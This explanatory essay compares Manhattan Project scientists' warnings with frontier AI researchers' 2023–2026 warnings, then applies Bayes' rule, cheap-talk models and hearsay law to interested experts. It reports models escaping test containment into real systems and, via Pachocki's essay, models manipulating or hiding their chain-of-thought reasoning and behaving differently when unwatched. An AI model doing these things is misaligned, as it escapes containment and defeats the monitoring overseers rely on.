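# The credibility of builders who warn about their own technology: atomic scientists and AI researchers

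## The atomic scientists, the AI researchers and what each group warned of

The atomic scientists were veterans of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that made the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. From 1945 they warned the public that the bomb could destroy civilisation and campaigned to bring it under international control. The AI researchers work, or used to work, at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 a number of them have warned that such systems could cause human extinction.

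Both groups are builders, meaning people who do technical work on the technology they warn about or lead an organisation that makes it. Most were also insiders, with access to information the public lacked. Their knowledge is a reason to listen to them. But builders share some responsibility for what the technology does and may profit from it, and people disagree about how much this should count against their warnings.

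People have compared the two groups for almost as long as there have been AI warnings. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the AI field should be having the discussions that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. Posner writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that the makers of the bomb saw science advancing faster than society could set moral limits, and felt powerless to impose any. AI engineers, Posner writes, are now raising a similar alarm.

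### The bomb: dissent in secret, then a public campaign

The American bomb began with a warning about Germany. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge a nuclear weapons programme, so that the United States would have the bomb before Germany did. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the reason many of the scientists had joined the project. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, had already left. Among those who stayed, the best-documented dissent came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, one of the project's main research sites.

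On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. *The Franck Report* (2017), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recounts that news of this decision reached the Chicago laboratory through Arthur Compton, and that a group under the physicist James Franck then formed a committee. The committee finished its report, written mostly by the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch, on 11 June.

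Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began *The Franck Report* by saying that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". They wrote as a few citizens who happened to know of a grave danger that the rest of mankind was unaware of.

They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself through secrecy, because the basic physics was common knowledge. British scientists, they said, already knew nearly as much as the Americans, and Soviet scientists had understood the essentials in 1940 and could retrace the remaining steps within a few years. They also argued that the Western powers could not corner the supply of uranium, since the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, was very unlikely to have none.

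Franck and colleagues did not think the United States could stay safe simply by building more bombs than anyone else. They argued that a larger arsenal would not stop a surprise attack, and that an enemy who feared falling behind would have a stronger motive to strike first. They estimated that within ten years a bomb containing perhaps 20 kilograms of active material could explode with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city. A sneak attack using ten tons of this material might wreck 500 square miles or more. Without an agreement between nations, the only protection they could see was to scatter America's industry and the population of its big cities across the countryside, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

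That left international control, which the scientists thought could work in two ways. Countries could ration uranium ore so that none could get enough for a bomb, or they could mine freely and account for every pound. Either approach would need real inspection, because no nation could stake its existence on trusting others to keep an agreement. Without an agreement, the scientists expected an arms race to begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other countries might take three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

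The scientists therefore advised against an unannounced attack on Japan. They believed it would lose the United States the trust it needed to negotiate controls, so they proposed first demonstrating the weapon to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. They also argued that if the government thought international control was unlikely, it had reason to avoid even a demonstration, because waiting would delay the arms race and lengthen the American lead. Their case against early use did not, then, depend entirely on optimism about diplomacy or on humanitarian feeling.

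Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the Interim Committee met on 21 June to review its own conclusions and reaffirmed them, and the public could not read the report until early 1946. Army censors had altered it by then. The scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, but a censor changed "million" to "thousand", and someone inked out a whole sentence elsewhere.

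Szilard, who had sat on Franck's committee, next tried to reach the President directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) is dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion in New Mexico. Sixty-nine colleagues signed it with him, including the physicist Eugene Wigner and the director of the biology division, but also junior chemists, research assistants and a technician.

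The petition's signers conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare", but they asked Truman to rule out using the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They also warned that if rival powers held such weapons without control after the war, every nation's cities would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". *Szilard Petition, cover letter* (Szilard, 1945) went with an earlier draft to colleagues at the project's other sites. In it, Szilard wrote that people everywhere condemned the Germans who had kept silent about Nazi crimes, and that the project's scientists would have far less excuse for silence.

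All of this took place in secret. The public campaign began only after August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki revealed the weapon's existence. *Organizational Dynamics of Atomic Scientists*, a thesis, describes how the Chicago scientists gained political influence after the war. During the war they had no formal channel to decision-makers, and most of their memoranda had no effect. Afterwards they formed national organisations and became a lobby that politicians respected, notably in the fight over the Atomic Energy Act. The chief organisation was the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. In December 1945, Rabinowitch and other Chicago veterans also started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine now best known for its Doomsday Clock. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, treats the Franck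 Report as part of the magazine's pre-history.

*A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965) is the standard history of the campaign. The scientists argued that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that there was no effective defence against it, and that a nuclear arms race would probably destroy civilisation. They concluded that the world had to choose between international control and an arms race. The Franck Report already contained all of this. The claims about monopoly and defence rested largely on physics and industrial capacity, which the scientists knew at first hand. The claim about where an arms race would lead was much more a judgement about how governments behave, a subject on which Franck's committee had disclaimed any special authority.

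### AI: from Hinton to the resignations of 2026

The AI warnings have no single founding document, and the people who made them did not all warn of the same thing.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's risks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton told *The New York Times* he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. Lichtenberg also gives Hinton's odds of an AI-driven catastrophe as 10 to 20 percent, a figure better known from Hinton's later interviews than from 2023.

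The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, was the shortest of the warnings. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories at publication. They included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, and the chief executives of three frontier labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism and proposes no remedy, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could have signed it, as could someone who put it at one in two.

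A different complaint surfaced in May 2024, when two senior figures left OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, resigned amid disputes over how much to prioritize safety. Jan Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This criticism concerns the company's conduct, and a person could accept it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

The departures of February 2026 varied still more. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent people leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) within about a week, and noted that their reasons differed. Hawley's *A 'World in Peril'* (2026) printed in full the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse. In a much-quoted line, Sharma wrote that the world is in peril, but he blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises",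 of which AI was one. He also wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He mentioned hoping to study poetry and gave no estimate of the risk of extinction.

Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI in the same week, was worried about advertising. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she feared the company would come under pressure to use people's most private conversations with ChatGPT to manipulate them. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* quotes only one plain statement about existential danger from an employee that week, by Hieu Pham of OpenAI, who had not resigned. He wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". Leaving a lab is not always a protest against building AI. Dylan Scandinaro, who had just left Anthropic, wrote of a risk of "extreme and even irrecoverable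 harm" while announcing that he was joining OpenAI as its head of preparedness.

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that models under test had escaped the environments meant to contain them and got into real computer systems without permission. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was one of the companies affected. In July, staff across the frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signers; Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports more than 1,300.

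### September 2026

Four people spoke within a few days of one another in early September. News reports tended to present their claims as a single warning, although the claims differ in content and strength.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on the company's website on 6 September (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that internal results led him to expect that AI progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. He was concerned that "no one is prepared" for the consequences. His main technical worry was generalisation. Developers train a model to behave well in the situations they can think of, but they cannot be sure how it will act in situations unlike those, especially if it believes nobody is watching.

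OpenAI's main safeguard against this has been to monitor the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. The idea is that if training rewards only the outcome, not the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other programs, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

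Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped labs would slow down voluntarily until they shared safety standards, and he wanted those standards to become mandatory, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them. In the same essay he defended continued work. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other people's AI, and he said that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He gave no probability of disaster and did not use the word "extinction".

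Jacob Coxon, 27, was blunter when he announced on X on Tuesday 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had spent only the last four months at Anthropic and that he gave up shares by leaving when he did. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives".

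In his most widely shared sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private, and that this was no marketing stunt. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes the thread at length, including his assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He thought agreements between American labs to slow down had become more feasible, but doubted that the world was on course to avoid a global race, and said that preventing one might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

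Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a particular breach, which matters because critics soon complained that he had offered no evidence. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly notes that Coxon never called the safety work at either company fake, only inadequate to the pressure around it.

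Two of his colleagues backed him publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that Hubinger put his personal estimate above 10 percent within the next decade. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Coxon had written about what people thought possible by 2030, whereas Hubinger's estimate ran to about 2036.

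Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He did not put a number on the risk. He wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible developers would otherwise win. He said existing methods can "nudge" a model towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align it, and that the plan, so far as there is one, is to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment to train the next. Marks stays at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely.

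### Who is speaking

Phrases such as "AI insiders" or "the labs" cover speakers in quite different positions. A company speaks through statements that its management has approved. When Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI also published its own post, in which, Fortune (2026) reports, the company stressed that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". The post was much more reassuring than the essay. Shortly before Coxon left, Anthropic had said that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict. It made no corporate response in the first days after his resignation.

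Executives such as Pachocki, Altman and Amodei can sign their own names to a warning, but they also run the business and have some power to do what they ask for. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that at Davos in early 2026, Amodei said AI was advancing too fast and called for regulation to make the industry's leaders slow down.

Current employees, such as Hubinger, Marks and Pham, see the work from inside and depend on the company for their living, but do not run it. (The Next Web calls Hubinger an executive, though he leads a research field and does not run the firm.) Former employees, such as Hinton, Leike, Sharma and Coxon, no longer answer to the employer, but their knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave. They may also keep a financial interest; Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI. Some warnings come from more than one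 of these groups. Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and ordinary staff all signed the July letter.

The case of the atomic scientists has fewer of these complications, because they had one employer during the war and no product to sell. The table lists the main differences.

| | Atomic scientists | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A wartime government project under the US Army | Private companies in competition with each other |
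| Pay | Salaries, with no company shares to hold | Salaries and commonly shares, in firms preparing to list on the stock market |
| Secrecy | Military classification, with the Espionage Act behind it | Trade secrets and unreleased models, though some staff post their opinions openly |
| Had events shown the danger? | The bomb's power, yes, from August 1945; an arms race or a war between nuclear powers, not yet | In part: models have broken into real computer systems, but nothing near extinction has happened |
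| Before or after use? | In secret before Hiroshima, in public after it | After AI products went on sale, but before the more powerful systems they fear exist |

In the last row, "use" means different things in the two columns. A speaker in 1946 could point to Hiroshima and say that the next war would bring more of the same. Pachocki and Coxon were writing mainly about systems they expect within a few years, and today's models are evidence about those systems but not examples of them.

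### Credibility, moral standing and influence

People who argue about these warnings often confuse three separate matters. One is credibility, which is how much reason a person's word gives us to believe a claim, and which depends on the person's knowledge and honesty. Suppose an engineer who knowingly approved a faulty brake tells a driver that it is going to fail. The driver should believe the warning, even though the engineer has no standing to criticize a mechanic for carelessness.

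The engineer has lost moral standing, which is a person's entitlement to blame others or make demands of them. A person can also have standing without expertise. A survivor of Hiroshima, for example, had every right to condemn the people who made the bomb but no special knowledge of how soon the Soviet Union would have one.

Influence is the effect a warning has on what people or governments do, whether or not the warning deserved belief. Szilard and his co-signers knew more about the bomb than almost anyone alive, but neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw their petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Coxon's post, by contrast, passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and roughly one million for Sharma's. Within about 48 hours, Senator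 Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the American public had turned against new data centres earlier in the year. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to think him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

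## How much a warning from an interested expert should change a listener's mind

Credibility, unlike influence, can be put into rough numbers. A listener who hears a warning has an earlier opinion about the danger and a new fact, which is that this particular person chose to speak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two. It is simplest with odds in place of probabilities, so that a 10 percent chance of danger becomes odds of 1 to 9:

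odds of danger after the warning = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the person would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would give it if there were no danger. The higher the ratio, the more the warning should raise the listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real, and if the ratio is 1, the estimate should not change.

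### A worked example

Suppose a town lies below an old dam, and a resident thinks there is a 10 percent chance the dam is unsafe. Dunn, who owns a firm that repairs dams, announces that this one is likely to fail. The resident thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Dunn would say this if the dam were unsafe and, because she would profit from the repairs, a 40 percent chance that she would say it if the dam were sound. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 40, or 2. Her warning therefore raises the odds that the dam is unsafe from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of about 18 percent.

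Suppose instead that the warning comes from Pell, who designed the dam and still works for the company that owns it. He stands to lose his reputation and perhaps his job. The resident thinks the probability that Pell would speak is also 0.8 if the dam were unsafe, but only 0.08 if it were safe. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 9, and the probability that the dam is unsafe rises to about 53 percent.

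Dunn's interest weakens her warning considerably, but it would be a mistake to ignore her. Her warning nearly doubled the estimate, to 18 percent, which is a good reason to send an inspector. It would provide no evidence only if she were just as likely to give it whether or not the dam was safe, which would make the ratio 1. This is the case for a contractor who tells every town that its dam is failing.

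Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real person, and the listener's conclusion also depends on how likely they thought the danger was before the warning. Someone who began at 1 percent would go to 2 percent after hearing Dunn, or to about 9 percent after hearing Pell. Two people with the same view of a warner's honesty can therefore still disagree about the danger.

The figure of 0.08 has to cover Pell's honest mistakes as well as his lies. The prospect of losing his job might keep him from lying, but it would not improve his engineering judgment. If he sincerely saw danger in a fifth of all sound dams and always spoke up when he did, his ratio could be no higher than 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. A warning with that ratio would bring the resident's estimate to about 31 percent.

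Ignorance can weaken a warning more than a personal stake does. A retired teacher with nothing to gain, who cannot tell ordinary seepage from a dangerous leak, might raise the alarm with probability 0.6 if the dam were unsafe and 0.4 if it were sound. Her ratio is 1.5, lower than Dunn's. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who faces this kind of trade-off, between an adviser who shares the leader's aims but knows less and one who knows more but is more biased. They find that the leader should give up the better-informed adviser if that adviser's bias is large enough. But Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, show that more competent advisers can also give less informative advice.

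### What silence tells the listener

If Dunn's warning is a reason to worry more, her silence must be a reason to worry less. She would stay silent with probability 0.2 if the dam were unsafe and 0.6 if it were sound. Her silence therefore cuts the odds that the dam is unsafe to a third, from 1:9 to 1:27, which is a probability of about 3.6 percent.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Calibrate Your Ad Response* that a person who expects a car advertisement to make them like the car more is biased, because no piece of information should change an estimate on average. The dam example fits this rule. The resident should expect a 44 percent chance that Dunn speaks and a 56 percent chance that Dunn stays silent. Weighted by those chances, the estimates of 18.2 percent after speech and 3.6 percent after silence average to the original 10 percent.

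A listener learns much less from silence when the person had reason to be afraid of speaking. Suppose Pell is so worried about his job that he would speak with probability 0.3 if the dam were unsafe and 0.03 if it were sound. His warning still has a ratio of 10, but his silence now lowers the estimate only to about 7.4 percent. In an extreme case, wartime secrecy barred the Manhattan Project scientists from speaking publicly whatever they thought, so newspaper readers could learn nothing from their silence before August 1945.

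| Warner | Would warn if danger is real | Would warn if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn, who profits from repairs | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 18% | 3.6% |
| Pell, who loses by speaking | 0.8 | 0.08 | 10 | 53% | 2.4% |
| Pell, if he fears for his job | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% | 7.4% |
| Teacher with no stake and no expertise | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 14% | 6.9% |
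| Contractor who always warns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | (never silent) |

### Cheap talk

The example assumed that Dunn's habits were fixed. But Dunn can predict how people will react to her, and they can realize that she has done so. Economists have studied this problem as "cheap talk", meaning messages that the sender can send without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot verify.

The classic treatment is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an expert observes the true state and sends a message to a listener, who chooses an action that affects them both. The listener knows how the expert's wishes differ from the listener's own. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the expert never reports the exact state. The possible states divide into bands, and the message reveals only which band the true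 state lies in.

*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a version simple enough to work by hand. The damage to the dam can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The town wants its spending to match the damage, so it would spend 0.5 on damage of 0.5. Dunn always wants it to spend 0.1 more. If the town believed her figures, she would add 0.1 to each. The town would expect this and subtract 0.1, she would add more to compensate, and her exact figures would soon be meaningless.

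Dunn can still credibly say whether the damage is "minor", meaning below 0.3, or "serious", meaning above it. The town then responds with the midpoint of the range she names, which is 0.15 for minor damage and 0.65 for serious damage. If the true damage is exactly 0.3, she would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so she does not care which word she uses. Below 0.3 she prefers the response to "minor", and above it she prefers the response to "serious", so she has no reason to lie about which range the damage is in.

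How much Dunn can convey depends on how far apart she and the town are. If she wanted only 0.05 more than the town did, she could use three bands. If she wanted 0.25 more, nothing she said would carry information. When she uses two bands, "minor" narrows the damage down to three tenths of the scale and "serious" only to seven tenths, so an expert known to lean towards alarm tells the town more when she is reassuring.

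Wolitzky notes that if the listener has only two options and the sender always wants the same one, no cheap-talk message is credible. Dunn would be in that position if she wanted the repair contract whatever the state of the dam. Her figures of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore make sense only if something stops her from raising the alarm every time, perhaps her conscience or her reputation in other towns. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with speakers like this, who have some reason not to lie.

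A speaker whose overall aim never changes may still be believable when comparing two things. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. The buyer cannot trust the seller's praise of either, but can trust a statement about which is better, since helping the buyer choose makes a sale more likely. With this advice, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. Similarly, the town might believe Dunn when she says the spillway is in worse condition than the wall, provided she would earn the same from repairing either. Wolitzky warns that the result may be fragile, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could start to determine what the seller says.

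### Advice against an adviser's known bias

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), a study of how a rational decision-maker should use imperfect advice, the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that the best adviser is not always a neutral one. Myers (1998) applies his argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explaining that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation alerts the decision-maker to something that a neutral adviser's recommendation could not.

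Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's model in a way that lets us calculate the size of the effect. Suppose a new dam could bring a region anything from a loss of 100 million to a gain of 100 million, with every value equally likely. An adviser knows the true value and will personally gain the equivalent of 80 million if the dam is built. The adviser will recommend building it unless the region would lose more than 80 million.

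A "yes" from this enthusiast raises the region's expected gain from zero to only 10 million. A "no" lowers it to a loss of 90 million, because the adviser would give up such a large private benefit only if the project were terrible. A neutral adviser's answer would move the expectation up or down by 50 million. The enthusiast's "no" is therefore much stronger evidence than a neutral adviser's, and the enthusiast's "yes" is much weaker.

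The neutral adviser is still the better one to hire, because the enthusiast gives the informative "no" only one time in ten. If the region follows the advice, it gains 25 million on average with the neutral adviser and 9 million with the enthusiast. Letterie and Swank conclude, as Calvert did, that a decision-maker who wants information should consult someone with similar leanings. They also find that extreme advisers are useless. An adviser who stood to gain more than 100 million would say "yes" whatever the facts.

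*Audi Alteram Partem*, an experiment on how people choose their sources, used a more extreme set-up. Experts who knew the truth reported it, and the others reported the answer they favoured. If an expert reported an answer they didn't favour, it had to be true, because only an expert who knew the truth would do that.

There is some evidence that people reason this way outside the laboratory. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) studied newspaper endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections. They used survey data on about 32,000 people, which recorded the newspaper each person read and the interview date, to compare a newspaper's readers before and after it endorsed a candidate. Endorsements of the Democrat moved readers less when they came from left-leaning newspapers than from neutral or right-leaning ones, and the reverse was true for endorsements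 of the Republican. Endorsements from extremely biased newspapers had little or no effect.

This reasoning assumes that the listener knows whether the adviser gains or loses by giving a warning, which is often disputed when the adviser is a builder. Pell seemed to be speaking against his own interest, but suppose his company is also bidding for the contract to replace the dam. The resident now thinks it equally likely that Pell gains by speaking, like Dunn, and that he loses by it. His chance of giving a false warning becomes the average of 0.4 and 0.08, which is 0.24. The ratio drops to about 3.3 and the estimate to 27 percent, which is closer to the 18 percent for Dunn than to the earlier 53 percent for Pell. When Jacob Coxon insisted in September 2026 that the fears of AI developers were no marketing stunt, he was in effect arguing about the chance of a false warning.

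### Statements against interest in court

American law has a rule that rests on similar reasoning. Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts, because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. But Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for a statement against interest if the speaker is unavailable. A reasonable person must have been willing to make the statement only if they believed it, because it was so damaging to their property or finances, weakened their legal claim against someone, or exposed them to liability.

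The federal rule is based on the assumption that people do not make statements that damage themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true", as quoted in a report from New Jersey Courts. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court added that this holds even for people "who are not especially honest". The rule relies on the ordinary wish to stay out of trouble, so it does not require a speaker of good character.

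The Court read the exception narrowly, however. Suppose Pell has moved abroad and cannot testify, but he once wrote to a friend, "I approved the concrete knowing it was too weak, and the inspector took money to pass it." The first claim damages Pell, but the second damages the inspector and may even help Pell by spreading the blame. Under *Williamson*, only the claim about the concrete qualifies, because people can easily attach a false accusation to a true confession. A listener can read a resignation letter the same way, giving more weight to what the writer admits than to what they say about rivals.

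The law also does not always accept a statement just because it damages the speaker. If someone offers a confession of this kind in a criminal trial, the rule requires corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy. Under a 2024 amendment, judges must consider any independent evidence for or against the statement, as well as factors such as its timing and the speaker's likely motives. The exception tests whether the speaker believed the statement, and Pell could be sincere about the concrete and still have misread the test results.

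### Choosing between experts who disagree

So far the resident has heard one expert at a time. More often, another engineer will say that the dam is fine. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson, whom he calls a novice, can reasonably prefer one expert to another without becoming an expert too. He lists five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
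2. whether other experts agree with them;
3. how qualified judges rate their expertise, including through formal credentials;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

A novice will find it hard to use the arguments directly, because many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. But the novice can still see whether each side answers the other's objections. If Dunn always does and her opponent never does, this is some sign that she knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, and he is cautious about it because quick, fluent answers may also come from debating practice or good coaching.

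Agreement among experts strengthens a claim only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show that a follower who repeats whatever a leader believes, true or false, adds no evidence to the leader's testimony. Credentials have a related weakness, since they ultimately reflect agreement among the people who awarded them.

Goldman defends the common-sense view that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, none that the other is, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the other. He stresses that interests can distort experts' sincere opinions as well as lead them to lie. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored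 by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Still, the gap suggests that readers should give less weight to favourable conclusions from company-sponsored studies and more to unfavourable ones.

Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious than one expert's bias, because it is harder for outsiders to see. Researchers competing for funds may get into the habit of exaggerating how strong their evidence is. If all the dam engineers in the country depend on repair contracts, a resident will not learn much by asking ten more of them.

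Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best guide. Novices can often check past answers themselves, because many statements that only an expert can judge at first become easy to check later. In 2000 most people could not have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to look up and see. If Dunn predicted that six dams would leak, and people in those towns later saw the water coming through, the resident has good reason to take her seriously about a seventh. The method is less useful for a kind of disaster that has never happened, since the novice can only check the expert's predictions about smaller things.

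Some philosophers doubt that any of this helps the novice much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), a reply to Goldman and his successors, agrees that trying to settle the question oneself is even less promising, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. Goldman himself calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". The resident can at least use his list to guess how likely Dunn would be to speak if the dam were unsafe, and if it were sound.

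### When the speaker's motives are beside the point

Suppose Pell argues in a letter to the local paper that the dam's spillway can carry only 2,000 cubic metres of water a second, while the river carried 3,000 in the flood of 1953. Another flood like that would fill the reservoir and send water over the top, which is likely to wash away an earth dam. A neighbour replies that Pell bears a grudge against his employer.

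The neighbour may be right about Pell's grudge against the company, but that doesn't answer Pell's argument. Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is the ad hominem fallacy. Pell's feelings don't change the capacity of the spillway, the size of the 1953 flood, or whether the conclusion follows from those facts.

It would be different if Pell had written only that he had worked on the dam for twenty years and was sure it would fail. Readers of that testimony would have only his word as a reason to believe in the danger, and his motives and competence directly affect how good a reason that is. Discounting his word because of a grudge would then not be a fallacy, but the same adjustment the resident made for Dunn.

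A listener can judge an argument directly, without trusting the speaker, if they can check the premises independently and follow the reasoning from the premises to the conclusion. Goldman calls the result direct justification. To check the premises, the listener might consult public flood records, for instance, or ask an engineer who has no stake in the matter.

Most warnings from experts combine reasoning that listeners can check with claims they have to take on trust. If Pell's figure for the spillway came from a confidential survey that only he had seen, the resident could follow all of his reasoning but would still have to take that figure on his word. Pell's motives would then be a reason to discount the figure, but not the rest of the argument.

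An argument can also mislead by omission, even when every premise is true. Economists distinguish cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which, as Kartik explains, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Pell, for example, might have left out that the company added a second spillway in 1990. His grudge gives the resident good reason to look for such an omission, but it doesn't change the flood records.

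## What builders know and how much of it they can show

The warnings of the atomic scientists and the AI researchers, like Pell's letter about the dam, mix evidence that anyone can check with claims that listeners have to take on trust. How much they have to take on trust depends on what people learn by building a technology and how much of it they are free to show.

### What people learn by building

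Some of what builders know is never written down, so an outsider could read every published paper and still lack it. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories. The designers relied on approximate computer models of nuclear explosions and needed years of practice to judge when to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that designers pass this judgement from person to person, and that it could be lost if nobody designed weapons for long enough.

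Builders may also doubt a technology more than its other supporters do. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, MacKenzie described a "certainty trough". The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how unreliable some of them were, while officials who supported the missiles and used the figures were the most confident. If AI is similar, a researcher who runs safety tests is a better guide to their weaknesses than a manager who cites the results. But the researcher can't tell whether the model is dangerous just from knowing that a test is unreliable.

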